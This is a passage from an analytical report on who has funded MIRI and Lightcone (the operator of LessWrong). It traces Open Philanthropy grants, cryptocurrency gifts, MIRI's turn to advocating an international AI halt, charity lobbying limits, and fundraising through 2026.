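A 60% share implies a yearly budget of about $7.3 million, of which about $2.9 million would come from other donors or reserves. MIRI had spent $1.65 million in 2015. If Open Philanthropy had stopped funding it in 2020 and the rest of the money had still come in, MIRI could have stayed larger than it was before the grants. But it would have had to give up most of its growth and probably lay off many of the people it had hired.

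The other grants MIRI announced that April were small. EA Funds gave $100,000, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit that supports work on extinction risks, gave $300,000, half of what MIRI had expected.

### Whether the money changed the research

In November 2018 MIRI announced that its research would be "nondisclosed by default", meaning that staff would keep most new results inside the organization unless they decided that publishing a particular one would help safety. MIRI feared that some of its ideas could speed up the development of dangerous AI. It also wanted its researchers to be able to think without judging at each step whether an idea was safe to share.

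In 2016 Open Philanthropy wrote that after two years it would probably want a "stronger and easier-to-evaluate case" for MIRI's research, impressive results from MIRI's newer machine learning program, or some other new benefit. MIRI then made its work harder to evaluate. A funder that controlled MIRI would probably have objected, but Open Philanthropy gave MIRI another grant three months after the announcement, and a year later the largest grant MIRI had received.

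This is good evidence that the money did not determine MIRI's agenda. It's weaker evidence that MIRI would have defied its funder, because there is no sign that Open Philanthropy asked it to publish. The committee may have seen private material that satisfied it. MIRI's shift toward machine learning does not show that Open Philanthropy controlled it either, since MIRI announced that program in May 2016, before Open Philanthropy's first grant, and Open Philanthropy doubted that MIRI would be especially good at it.

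MIRI kept control of its research, but it was also closer to its funder, Open Philanthropy, than the 2012 quarrel suggests. Open Philanthropy's 2016 assessment described MIRI as part of the EA community and as "particularly well-aligned with our values, particularly with respect to effective altruism". Christiano, the adviser most optimistic about MIRI's work, had collaborated with MIRI. Open Philanthropy asked for papers by newer staff partly to avoid a conflict of interest.

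### The end of the grants

The last general grant covered 2020 and 2021. The four general grants add up to $14,606,250, and Open Philanthropy gave another $150,000 for a program to retrain people for AI safety work. Together they account for the $14.7 million that the EA Forum counted up to July 2022, so no large grant can have followed in that time. (Open Philanthropy also paid $100,000 through MIRI to AI Impacts, a separate project that studies strategic questions about AI.)

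Neither side appears to have explained publicly why the support ended. In December 2020 MIRI said that the research it had started in 2017 had largely failed, which would have made a renewal harder to justify. MIRI then received large cryptocurrency gifts in 2021, so it may not have needed to ask for a renewal. Open Philanthropy closed the committee in February 2022 and gave its work to two new teams. MIRI did not receive money from Moskovitz on a large scale again until his gift in 2026.

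## Cryptocurrency donations to MIRI

While Open Philanthropy's grants were growing, MIRI also received money from people who had grown rich on cryptocurrency. In the years for which MIRI has published figures, these gifts came to about $24 million, valued at the time of each gift, compared with $15.9 million in total from Open Philanthropy. Two gifts in the spring of 2021 made up five-sixths of the $24 million. They arrived in the last year that Open Philanthropy's general grants covered, and they are a large part of why MIRI held no fundraiser between 2019 and 2025.

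### Gifts from 2011 to 2018

The Singularity Institute began accepting Bitcoin around early 2011, when one coin was worth less than a dollar. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Singularity Institute now accepts donations via Bitcoin*, one reader doubted that it would bring in much money any time soon. Another donated 0.05 bitcoin, then worth about four cents, because there seemed to be nothing else to do with it.

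The first large gift came from Jed McCaleb, who created the first Bitcoin exchange, Mt. Gox, and the payments network Ripple, whose currency is XRP. By January 2014 he had given MIRI XRP then worth $525,000. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review* (2014), Thiel gave less than half as much in the same fundraising year. MIRI found the gift hard to value and too large to keep in a single asset, so it invited supporters to buy some of the XRP. By late March it had sold about a quarter for $227,000, a price at which the whole gift would have been worth about $900,000.

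MIRI received much more during the 2017 boom. It raised $5.85 million that year, about 42% of it in cryptocurrency, according to its *2017 in review* (2018). The cryptocurrency gifts, about $2.5 million, exceeded the year's spending of just under $2.1 million. The year's largest gift of Ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, arrived unannounced in May. Most of the rest came during the December fundraiser, including a gift near the end from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin.

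| When | Donor | Asset | Value at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| By January 2014 | Jed McCaleb | XRP | $525,000 |
| May 2017 | Anonymous investor | Ether | $1.01 million |
| December 2017 | Vitalik Buterin | Ether | $764,970 |
| December 2017 | Christian Calderon | Bitcoin | $367,575 |
| December 2017 | Three professional poker players | Bitcoin | $295,899 |
| 2018 | Anonymous investor in Canada | Probably Ether | $1.02 million |
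| By May 2021 | Anonymous investor | MKR | $15,592,829 |
| May 2021 | Vitalik Buterin | Ether | $4,378,159 |

Although Open Philanthropy aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget, it supplied only 21% of MIRI's income in 2017 and about 27% in 2018. MIRI was saving much of the difference. If Open Philanthropy had withdrawn at the end of 2017, MIRI could have continued at its existing size for well over a year on that year's other donations.

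### The two gifts of 2021

MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021) announced a gift of 3,001 MKR from an anonymous investor. MKR is a token whose holders vote on the rules of MakerDAO, an Ethereum project that issues a currency meant to hold a steady value. MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829. The donor allowed it to spend up to $2.5 million a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 became available in 2025. On May 12, the day before the announcement, Buterin made a surprise gift of 1,050 Ether, worth $4,378,159.

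Because MIRI announced the two gifts together, some accounts treat them as one. Longterm Wiki, for example, credits Buterin with about $15 million in 2021. That figure contradicts both MIRI's announcement and its list of top contributors, which gives Buterin's lifetime total as $5,411,216.

It is less clear which earlier gift the MKR donor made. The 2021 announcement identified the donor as the Ethereum investor who gave $1.01 million in 2017. But MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* attributes the 2021 gift to someone who also gave in 2018, and lists the 2017 investor as a different person. The two earlier gifts were nearly the same size and both anonymous, so someone at MIRI may have mixed them up. Either way, the MKR donor has given about $16.6 million, slightly more than Open Philanthropy.

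The two gifts came to $19.97 million. That was enough for 2.7 to 3.3 years at the $6 million to $7.5 million that MIRI, in December 2020, expected to spend in 2021. It was enough for 3.7 years at the $5.4 million MIRI actually spent in 2022, the year it spent least in the period. But the donor of the MKR limited how fast MIRI could spend it, so that gift could cover only 33% to 42% of the 2021 budget. MIRI had to find the rest from Buterin's gift, Open Philanthropy's last grant, its savings and other donors.

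Over the five years of the MKR gift, the two donations were worth roughly 60% to 70% of what MIRI spent. This estimate uses the yearly expenses of $5.4 million to $7.7 million that MIRI (2024) gives for 2019 to 2023, and the $7.1 million that MIRI expected to spend in 2025. MIRI ended 2024 with about $16 million in reserve. Without the $20 million, it would have had to raise more elsewhere or cut its staff before then.

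### What the money allowed MIRI to do

The gifts came when MIRI would have struggled to write a grant application. It had just largely given up on its main research project, which Soares described in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) as an attempt to find a basis for AI that people could align without relying on the usual methods of machine learning. Some staff were leaving. MIRI was considering several replacements for the project, including a home for many different research approaches, and was thinking of moving out of the Bay Area. It decided not to hold a fundraiser until it had firmer plans to show donors.

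Grantmakers usually want to know what their money will fund, and MIRI could not yet tell them. The MKR donor had limited how fast MIRI could spend the donation but announced no conditions on what it could be spent on. MIRI could therefore shrink its research program in 2021 and 2022, consider what to do next, and begin moving into public communication and policy in 2023 before it had to find out whether anyone would fund the new work. In 2024 it still did not know how many of its previous funders would support that work.

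MIRI credits this freedom to the support it received in 2020 and 2021, some of which came from Open Philanthropy. Its lower spending also helped. But Open Philanthropy's grants ended before MIRI changed direction, and cryptocurrency donations were the more important source of funding for those later years.

### Why crypto investors gave to MIRI

Many people in the rationalist community heard about Bitcoin early. Hal Finney, who received the first Bitcoin transaction, and Wei Dai, one of the first people Bitcoin's unknown inventor contacted, both wrote on LessWrong. Scott Alexander, a prominent LessWrong writer, looked back on this in *A LessWrong Crypto Autopsy* (2018). In the first LessWrong post about Bitcoin, in early 2011, a user called Gwern suggested that a coin then worth 91 cents could one day be worth $10,000, a price it passed within seven years.

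Most readers did nothing about it. In a survey of Alexander's blog readers, 15% of those who had come from LessWrong had made more than $1,000 from crypto by December 2017, compared with 9% of all respondents, and 3% had made more than $100,000. Alexander gave the community a C for this and himself an F. But even a few newly rich readers who already worried about AI could change the finances of a charity that spent $2 million a year.

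In early 2014, MIRI asked nearly everyone who had given it more than $3,000 the year before how they had first come across it. Of the about 35 people who answered, 21 named Yudkowsky's posts on *Overcoming Bias* or LessWrong, and another four named his Harry Potter fan fiction.

A matching campaign in November 2018 gives better evidence about crypto holders. The blockchain company WeTrust offered to match gifts of Ether to 18 nonprofits, using a formula Buterin had helped design that favored charities with many separate donors. MIRI received 64 qualifying donations, and the Lupus Foundation came second with 22. MIRI therefore received more than 91% of the matching money, according to its *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019). MIRI gained only about $31,000 from the whole campaign, but probably few charities had as many supporters who owned Ether and knew how to send it.

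This explains the many modest gifts better than the few huge ones. The 2014 survey came before nearly all the crypto money, and nobody has said publicly how the anonymous investors first heard of MIRI. They may have been LessWrong readers, or they may have found MIRI through effective altruism, since by 2014 MIRI said it had great difficulty attracting donors who had not already spent time with the ideas of EA, rationality or AI risk.

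### Whether the donors are linked to EA

None of the crypto donors in the table belongs to the narrow list of EA-linked funders. The broad sense is harder to apply.

Buterin belongs in it. In the same week as his 2021 gift to MIRI he gave $54 million in Ether to GiveWell, more than twelve times as much. EA was still a small part of what he supported that month. According to the EA Forum discussion *Vitalik Buterin just donated $54M in ETH to GiveWell*, he also gave tokens with a face value of $1 billion to Covid relief in India and $330 million to the Methuselah Foundation, which funds research against aging. (Most of those tokens were new and thinly traded, and their prices collapsed when the news got out, so the charities' true receipts were probably much lower.)

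A later post on the same forum, about a 2021 campaign, was titled *How effective altruists influenced Vitalik Buterin to donate*, but Greg Colbourn, one of the people involved, said only that they "might well have had some influence". Buterin had been giving to MIRI since at least 2017, so the campaign cannot explain how his support began. He has also given $993,000 to Lightcone. He seems to have several interests as a donor, and EA and the rationalist organizations are two of them.

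McCaleb's tie to EA is weaker. In a guest post for MIRI's winter fundraiser, *Jed McCaleb on Why MIRI Matters*, he said he expected human-level AI sooner than most people did and valued a research group that did not have to make a profit. He did not mention effective altruism or compare MIRI with other charities. He has advised MIRI, and he is first on LessWrong's list of donors to Lightcone, with $1 million. He also supports the Topos Institute, a mathematical research group that has received money from Tallinn, SFF and the Centre for Effective Altruism. Nearly every donor in AI safety shares a grantee with EA funders, so this is weak evidence that he works closely with them. Based on these gifts alone, McCaleb is a rationalist donor rather than an EA-linked one, though his other philanthropy could change that.

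Effective altruists also helped transfer some of the money. The Canadian investor's $1.02 million went through Rethink Charity Forward, which gives Canadians a tax-efficient way to support charities popular in EA. The poker players gave through Raising for Effective Giving. A donor could use either service just to save tax or paperwork, so using one doesn't make someone an effective altruist. But MIRI still relied on EA institutions for some money that EA did not control.

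The MKR donor supplied about two-thirds of MIRI's crypto funding. As long as that person remains anonymous, outsiders can't tell whether most of that funding was independent of EA in the broad sense.

### The risk from crypto prices

A charity that accepts cryptocurrency risks that the coins may lose value before it sells them and that donors may give less when prices are low. MIRI has dealt with the first risk by selling. It started selling McCaleb's XRP within a few months and also sold the MKR. By 2024, it held most of its reserves in American and foreign stocks and bonds. Selling early means giving up any later gains, but that is probably the right choice for a charity with salaries to pay.

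MIRI has no such remedy for the second risk. Crypto holders provided 66% of its December fundraiser in 2017 and about 6% a year later, after prices had fallen. The 2018 fundraiser still beat its main target, raising $951,817, because supporters made good use of several matching offers. The 2019 fundraiser raised $601,120 against a goal of $1 million, and some donors told MIRI that they were waiting for a better Ether price. MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* also listed several other possible reasons, including a change in American tax law and MIRI's secrecy about its research, but MIRI did not know how much each had mattered. The review noted that one to four large donors, often people who gave only once or irregularly, usually determined how a fundraiser turned out.

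The crypto boom also helped MIRI grow to a size that it later needed its EA funder, Open Philanthropy, to maintain. MIRI had planned to spend about $2.8 million in 2018, but after the unexpected income of 2017 it spent just over $3.75 million, according to its *2018 in review* (2019). Part of the increase went to things it could easily stop, such as workshops and about $170,000 for internships. But MIRI also raised some salaries and paid around $300,000 to secure and renovate a larger office. By 2020 its spending had reached $7.4 million, and Open Philanthropy was paying for more than half of it.

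The limit on the MKR gift prevented a repeat of this. MIRI could not use $15 million to double its staff in a year. It had also already sold the tokens, so it had a predictable sum to plan with even if crypto prices collapsed.

The crypto market was weak again in late 2025, when MIRI's fundraiser fell well short of its $6 million target. MIRI said that low prices for much of the quarter might have reduced gifts from donors who had been generous in boom years, but it also hadn't run a fundraiser for six years. The anonymous gift of $2.9 million followed in January 2026. MIRI's current list of its largest contributors includes an Ethereum investor who gave in 2026, ranked between Buterin at $5.4 million and Tallinn at $1.6 million. The $2.9 million gift would fit that position. If this was the same person, MIRI received one of its largest crypto-linked donations soon after a downturn, apparently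 before prices had recovered.

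## MIRI's turn to public communication and policy, and who pays for it

MIRI spent most of its history looking for a way to build superintelligent AI safely, but by December 2025, when it asked the public for money again, it wanted governments to stop anyone from building it. MIRI had paid for this change from its savings, without needing a funder's approval, so the fundraiser was the first good evidence of who would fund the new work. Small donors and SFF gave a little over half the target. Two large gifts followed, the larger from Moskovitz, whose foundation had once paid for more than half of MIRI's budget.

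### Why MIRI gave up on solving alignment in time

Malo Bourgon, previously MIRI's chief operating officer, became its chief executive in October 2023 and published a new strategy three months later. In it, MIRI wrote that alignment researchers anywhere were very unlikely to make enough progress before people lost control of an AI smarter than themselves. In fall 2023, MIRI had polled most of its researchers on when artificial general intelligence would arrive. The median answer was nine years, although one researcher said 52. MIRI had been working on alignment since about 2003, so nine more years probably seemed short.

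This pessimism predated the new strategy. Yudkowsky had written in late 2021 that he saw no way out "through hard work alone", and MIRI spent much of the next year explaining why it expected existing plans to fail. But MIRI's opinion of outsiders changed in 2023. ChatGPT had got people talking about AI, and they took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. Yudkowsky's article calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the most visited page on *Time* magazine's website for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. When Bourgon attended a Senate forum on AI, Chuck Schumer opened it by asking the guests how likely they thought doomsday was.

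Bourgon wrote that policy work seemed "very unlikely to save us" but that the other plans MIRI knew of looked worse. In a footnote he included, his colleague Lisa Thiergart argued that MIRI had the greater advantage in research, and that technical arguments addressed to regulators, government advisers and AI companies would do more than philosophical ones addressed to the public. MIRI overruled her on its main priority, though its governance team now does some of the work she asked for.

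The January strategy also promised to expand the research team, but within months MIRI stopped supporting Agent Foundations, the program whose papers Open Philanthropy's reviewers had examined in 2016. In the comments on a June newsletter from MIRI (2024), an employee wrote that the leadership no longer had enough hope in the program, but that its existence did more good than harm. Soares and Yudkowsky thought that people should not attempt alignment at all at their current level of intelligence, and should first find ways to make themselves smarter.

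MIRI now tells visitors to its website that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency".

### The campaign for a halt

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's case in five steps. AI can become far more capable than people. A system that capable will probably pursue goals, and those goals will probably be the wrong ones. Building it would then be lethal, but governments can still prevent this if they act forcefully enough.

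Gretta Duleba, who managed MIRI's communications, published a plan for spreading this message in May 2024. MIRI wanted the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide (MIRI 2024). Until they agreed, it asked governments and AI companies to build an "off-switch", the legal and technical arrangements that would let them stop dangerous projects later. Duleba expected normal politics to reduce any milder proposal to useless compromises. She mainly wanted to reach policymakers and their staff, but also some of their advisers, particularly those with a background in national security, and the voters whom elected officials want to please.

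Several people had advised MIRI to be more diplomatic. Duleba replied that many other organizations already took that approach, and that many of their staff agreed with MIRI in private. In 2016 Open Philanthropy complained that MIRI's undiplomatic manner put off mainstream researchers. In 2024 MIRI made bluntness its policy. That would have been harder if Open Philanthropy had still been paying for half of its work.

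Some commenters on LessWrong criticized the plan. One, who put the chance of doom below 20%, objected that MIRI relied on analogies and made no predictions that anyone could check before the disaster. Another answered that end points can be easier to predict than the path to them, since scientists can forecast the climate of 2100 without knowing the weather in two months. A third replied that anyone who can forecast the climate of 2100 can also say something about 2040. The third commenter seems right, and the lack of checkable predictions is awkward for a charity whose donors have to rely on its judgment.

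MIRI's Technical Governance Team works on how a halt could operate. Its draft international agreement would cap the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system, ban research that leads toward superintelligence, and have inspectors track AI chips and check how their owners use them. The team also compared four ways governments might respond to advanced AI, and concluded that only a halt avoided an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe. MIRI already wanted a halt and so was likely to reach that conclusion, which probably makes the comparison less useful to policymakers than the practical details of the draft. In 2024 and 2025 the team took part in the working groups that drafted a code of practice for the European Union's AI Act. One of its researchers, Aaron Scher, spoke to the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers about how to verify an agreement.

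The book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* took more of MIRI's time in 2025 than anything else. It reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list that September, with endorsements from the economist Ben Bernanke, Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. Journalists disagreed sharply about it, as did prominent effective altruists. MIRI says various members of Congress reported that the book had a valuable effect on their thinking, but that it's too early to judge the effect with confidence. The authors had warned before publication that they would probably never "see a dime". MIRI spent far more on producing and promoting the book than it earned from it, and donors had to cover the loss as a campaign expense.

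Duleba had divided MIRI's output into durable "rock" content, such as books, and "wave" content that follows the news. AI StopWatch is wave content. Howe describes it in *Against the AI Framing Multiverse* as an experimental newsroom that part of the communications team launched in May 2026, after a month of closed testing. It covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction. MIRI hopes readers who come for those other subjects will become more willing to consider its views on the long-term danger.

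### How much a charity may lobby

MIRI (2025) told its newsletter subscribers that it was spending more and more time with policymakers in Washington. MIRI is a 501(c)(3) charity, so its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but it may not support or oppose candidates for office. It may lobby, but lobbying can't be a "substantial part" of its activities, and Congress never said exactly how much is substantial.

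A charity can choose a clearer rule based only on spending. The rule lets it spend up to 20% of the first $500,000 of its charitable budget on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, to a maximum of $1 million. If MIRI chose this rule and its whole $8 million budget for 2026 counted, it could spend $550,000 on lobbying, or about 7% of the budget. No more than a quarter of that, $137,500, could go to urging the public to contact legislators. A charity that exceeds its limit pays a 25% tax on the excess, and one that goes far over for several years can lose its tax exemption.

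These limits are less severe than they sound because the law defines lobbying narrowly. Lobbying means asking legislators to support or oppose specific legislation, or asking the public to press them to. Publishing a book about extinction is not lobbying, nor is explaining the danger to a senator, as Soares might, without taking a position on a bill. Charities may also testify when a legislative committee asks them to in writing. Under this spending rule, a treaty counts as legislation only once the president's representatives begin to negotiate it, so until then MIRI can promote its sample treaty without using any of its allowance.

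The line on lobbying will matter more as Congress takes up superintelligence. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban it, according to the newsletter *AI #185*. Asking a senator to vote for that bill is lobbying. MIRI had already come close to the line in June, when it urged readers to ask their representatives to support an international halt but named no bill.

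MIRI says that its legal status somewhat limits its policy programs, and that it works closely with organizations that are freer to engage in advocacy. A member of its communications team made the same point about Washington in reply to a question on the EA Forum. One common alternative is a 501(c)(4) organization, which can lobby without a spending limit but can't offer donors a tax deduction. Others would have to pay for much of the lobbying in a campaign for a halt, so MIRI's budget understates what the campaign would cost.

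### How savings paid for the change

Longterm Wiki puts MIRI's revenue at $25.6 million in 2021, the year of the two big cryptocurrency gifts. MIRI spent a total of between $23.5 million and $25.8 million from 2022 to 2025, according to its yearly figures. Its 2021 revenue was therefore enough to cover nearly all of its costs for the next four years, including its change of strategy.

MIRI's spending fell to $5.4 million in 2022 and was still only about $5.6 million in 2024, while it was recruiting for its new teams. MIRI called off a fundraiser planned for 2024 because it had spent less than expected and its investments had done well. It expected to finish the year with $16 million.

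In 2025 MIRI spent about $7.1 million and expected to end the year with $10 million in reserves, before counting any money from the fundraiser. Its reserves fell by about $6 million, so other donations and investment gains covered only about $1 million of its costs. Even with everything the fundraiser later brought in, MIRI ran a deficit of more than $2.5 million.

MIRI wanted to grow anyway. Its $8 million budget for 2026 includes about $3.2 million for outreach, $2.3 million for research, which is now mostly governance work, and $2.6 million for operations. Around two-thirds of the budget goes to staff, including $600,000 to $1 million for new hires. MIRI did not know whether it would hire one or two more writers and organizers or many more, and said this depended partly on the fundraiser. If it hired quickly, it could spend $10 million or more that year.

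### The December 2025 fundraiser

MIRI tries to keep two years' spending in reserve, which at $8 million a year means $16 million. It was $6 million short, so it set out to raise that amount. SFF offered to match the first $1.6 million that other donors gave before the end of the year.

By Christmas Eve, MIRI had received $514,853, less than a tenth of its target, and more than $1 million of the SFF money was still at risk. Donors then gave $1,287,584 in the last week, including $582,427 on December 31. These gifts made up 71% of the direct donations and secured the rest of the match. MIRI's first count in January was just over $1.6 million, barely reaching the threshold. Late checks and employer matching raised the total to $1,802,437. Many of the late donors may have been waiting to see whether the match was in danger, or giving at the end of the tax year, as Americans often do.

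About 350 people gave, though MIRI counts all its anonymous donors as one. Of these, 195 were new and 155 had given before. The returning donors gave 62% of the money, an average of about $7,200 each, against $3,500 for the new donors. MIRI had worried that the people who used to pay for alignment research would not pay for a public campaign, but many did. The new donors are at least as encouraging, because they made up more than half of the donors to MIRI's first fundraiser in six years, which came just after it published a bestseller.

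The fundraiser was MIRI's largest, but the $3.4 million it raised, including SFF's match, would cover only five months of the 2026 budget. Without the match, the donations from 350 donors would cover less than three months. MIRI has a loyal public following, but their donations alone can't sustain an organization of its present size.

### The gifts of early 2026

In January an anonymous donor offered MIRI $2.9 million to complete the fundraiser. Moskovitz's $10 million came shortly afterwards. The table adds each gift to the $10 million that MIRI expected to have at the end of 2025, and doesn't subtract what MIRI spent in the meantime.

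| Source | Amount | Reserves afterwards | Time they would last at $8 million a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | | $10.0 million | 15 months |
| About 350 donors | $1.8 million | $11.8 million | 18 months |
| SFF | $1.6 million | $13.4 million | 20 months |
| Anonymous donor | $2.9 million | $16.3 million | 24 months |
| Moskovitz | $10.0 million | $26.3 million | 39 months |

MIRI says its reserves roughly tripled, which slightly overstates the increase in these figures. More importantly, MIRI had already reached its two-year target before Moskovitz's money arrived, so it did not need his gift to survive or to keep its existing staff. The gift paid for growth and a longer period without fundraising.

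Little else about the gift is public. MIRI thanks "Dustin" but states no reason for the donation and no conditions on it. It also doesn't say whether the money came from his own account or from Good Ventures, or whether Coefficient Giving advised him. By contrast, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) gives the date and term of a much smaller grant and names the committee that investigated it. MIRI's wording suggests a personal gift, but charities often thank a founder for his foundation's money.

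Knowing who decided on the gift would help MIRI plan. If Coefficient Giving recommended it, then its staff have probably changed their minds about MIRI or found a way around whatever had stopped them, and they could recommend another. If Moskovitz decided alone, the next gift depends on his opinion alone. The law also lets a private foundation give general support to a charity that lobbies but bars it from earmarking a grant for lobbying, a ban that doesn't apply to individuals.

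The gift seems to make MIRI dependent on the largest donor in effective altruism again, but less so than in 2020 and 2021. Moskovitz gave more than five times as much as the 350 December donors together. His foundation had stopped funding the rationality community two years earlier, which showed that his support for such groups could end. But Open Philanthropy's grants covered about 60% of MIRI's budget in 2020 and 2021, while the $10 million will cover about 42% of an $8 million budget if MIRI spends it evenly over three years. MIRI also already has the money, so a quarrel with him now would threaten it less than one just before a grant renewal.

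The other reading is that Moskovitz has come to agree with MIRI. In a *New York Times* article from November 19, the day Anthropic went public, he said that AI was "moving too fast" and that Anthropic and its rivals should "slow down and stop racing" (partly reposted on LessWrong by Jacobine, 2026). He was an early investor in Anthropic and a former observer on its board, but he and Tuna had moved their shares into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling them. His spokesman would not name the nonprofit. A donor trying to protect the value of those shares would be unlikely to give $10 million to people who want to shut down companies like Anthropic.

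Even so, these remarks are weak evidence of a conversion. Moskovitz made them about ten months after the gift. By then the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and more than a thousand AI company employees and several chief executives had called for a possible slowdown, according to MIRI. Wanting companies to slow down had become a fairly common opinion, and it falls well short of wanting an international ban. The gift was also small for Moskovitz, equal to half a percent of the $2 billion that Coefficient Giving expected to give away in 2026. As the biggest funder of AI safety nonprofits, he could have backed MIRI as one of many bets while disagreeing with much of what Yudkowsky says.

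Moskovitz did not pay for the change of strategy. MIRI chose it in 2023, announced it in January 2024 and published the book before he gave anything. It doesn't seem to have softened its position since. In the spring of 2026 it published an article in The Hill, a Washington newspaper, asking the US government to lead a global halt. Its governance researchers had six papers accepted for a workshop at a major machine learning conference, and by December it had published memos on China's willingness to negotiate and on why people may not be able to switch off a rogue AI agent. AI StopWatch is broader and gentler in manner than the 2024 plan, but MIRI had said in December 2025, before the gift, that it planned to respond more to the news and hire someone to track it. MIRI has not tied any of these projects to Moskovitz's money. It says only that the new donations let it hire with more confidence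 and make more ambitious plans.

Hiring could also make MIRI dependent on him. If it spends $8 million a year and raises as much each winter as it did in December, including the match, its $26.3 million will last nearly six years. If it spends $10 million a year, the money will last about four years, after which MIRI will need another $6.6 million a year from new donors. Something similar happened after the cryptocurrency boom of 2017.

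## Who has paid for LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

LessWrong is much less financially secure than MIRI. Its operator, Lightcone, had about $200,000 in the bank when it asked the public for $3 million in late 2024, and less than a month of funding left when it asked again a year later. In 2022 most of its income had come from two funders closely tied to effective altruism. Both had stopped funding it by 2024, and other donors have only partly replaced them.

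### Who runs the two sites

LessWrong began in 2009 as a project of the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research center that studied humanity's long-term prospects. After MIRI stopped maintaining the site, activity fell to about a quarter of its peak. In his Manifund application, Habryka blamed the decline on outdated software and the lack of dedicated moderators.

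Few people expected his 2017 rebuild to work. That August, Scott Alexander predicted that nobody would revive LessWrong. Soares also bet against it, and conceded in 2021. By late 2024, most measures of activity were four to five times their 2017 level and about twice the old site's peak, according to *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people*, the appeal that opened the first of Lightcone Infrastructure's two recent fundraisers.

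Habryka's team did this work inside CFAR. The team became Lightcone on October 1, 2021 (LessWrong, *Lightcone Infrastructure*, 2021), but legally remained part of CFAR for about three more years. During that time, donors who wanted to support LessWrong had to give to CFAR, and CFAR's board formally had the final say. Habryka then set up a separate charity, which he runs, and took many of the staff with him. Impala's *Lightcone Infrastructure Inc*, a profile of that charity, lists LessWrong and the Alignment Forum among the research infrastructure the charity operates. So control of LessWrong has passed from one rationalist organization to another, and no EA organization has ever run it.

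Anyone can submit a post to LessWrong, though moderators screen newcomers. Only members, most of them established researchers, can post directly on the Alignment Forum. Their posts also appear on LessWrong, and members and moderators can promote an outsider's LessWrong post to the forum. The forum therefore adds little to LessWrong's costs and would be hard to keep going without it.

Researchers at AI companies are among those who rely on the Alignment Forum. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind wrote in 2020 that the forum had improved the field's teaching materials "from 0.1 to 3 out of 10".

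### Who paid up to 2022

From 2020 to early 2023, Lightcone spent an average of about $2.3 million a year, excluding the construction of Lighthaven. Its three big funders were Open Philanthropy, the FTX Future Fund and SFF. Habryka estimated, "extremely roughly", that the loss of the first two removed two-thirds of Lightcone's 2022 funding. On that estimate, EA-linked funders supplied about two-thirds of the money in the narrow sense of the term, and nearly all of it in the broad sense, which includes SFF.

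Open Philanthropy, EA's largest funder, had its own evidence that LessWrong was cost-effective. In 2020 it surveyed about 200 people who it thought were doing promising work on global catastrophic risks, and asked what had helped them get there. It weighted the answers by how valuable it expected each person's work to be, and compared the results with each program's cost. LessWrong cost $46 per unit of impact, the career advice charity 80,000 Hours cost $88, and the Centre for Effective Altruism and the EA Forum together cost $223.

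The survey's units are crude, and Open Philanthropy chose whom to invite, so the survey could not show how many people LessWrong had put off. But the results explain why an EA funder would pay for a site that EA did not control. Open Philanthropy wanted more people working on AI safety, and many of those already doing so had come through LessWrong.

The known amounts cover only part of Lightcone's income.

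| Funder | When | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| SFF | Second half of 2021 | $380,000, unconfirmed |
| FTX Future Fund | 2022 | Probably at least $3.4 million, about half of it later returned |
| Open Philanthropy | 2023 | $2.96 million |
| Vitalik Buterin | 2023 | About $1 million |
| Jed McCaleb | 2023 | $1 million |
| Scott Alexander | 2023 | $100,000 |
| About 600 donors | 2024–25 fundraiser | Just over $2 million |
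| SFF | 2025 | $1,311,000 recommended |

The 2021 figure comes from Longterm Wiki's *General Support of Lightcone Infrastructure* (2026), whose automatic check matched the amount but not the recipient. The FTX figure is an inference. Lightcone returned about half of what FTX had given it, and Tallinn and an organization linked to SFF provided $1.7 million to help fund the settlement. If all $1.7 million went to the repayment, FTX had given at least twice that amount.

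### How the mix changed after 2022

Lightcone's annual spending fell from $8 million to $3 million, mostly during 2023. Some of the drop probably came from finishing the renovation of Lighthaven. Buterin, McCaleb, Alexander and Patrick LaVictoire, who gave $50,000, together provided about $2.15 million in 2023, more than two-thirds of a year's spending at the new level. Open Philanthropy also made its last grant that year, so Lightcone never had to rely on individual donations alone while it was cutting back.

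Lightcone returned part of its FTX grants and spent another 15% on lawyers, which left it with about 35% of the money. Habryka wrote that the lawsuit had taken most of his energy for a year.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is now the largest institutional funder, but Lightcone receives less than SFF recommends. The *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $1,311,000 for Lightcone, of which $500,000 was a promise to match other people's gifts. Tallinn also treats part of the settlement money as an advance on future grants, so he expects to pay only half of what SFF recommends for Lightcone until the amounts he has withheld total $1.29 million. If that rule applied to the whole 2025 recommendation, it was worth about $655,000 in new money.

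(The same announcement names Lightcone as the receiving charity for at least four other projects, with recommendations of about $1.2 million. Lightcone only handles that money for them, so anyone who adds up every grant sent to Lightcone will get nearly twice the right figure.)

Lightcone's friendships also cost it money at SFF, where about half of the evaluators usually have to stay out of decisions about Lightcone because they are too close to its staff. A funder with no friends among the rationalists would avoid this problem but might also be less interested in LessWrong.

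In 2025 Lightcone received one more grant from an EA-linked funder, the EA Infrastructure Fund. It had never applied there before. In 2024 Habryka thought applying would be too awkward because he spent 10% to 20% of his time helping to run the Long-Term Future Fund, another part of EA Funds. He was grateful for the grant but did not expect another, because the fund's leadership was changing and he thought the new managers would worry much more about being associated with Lightcone.

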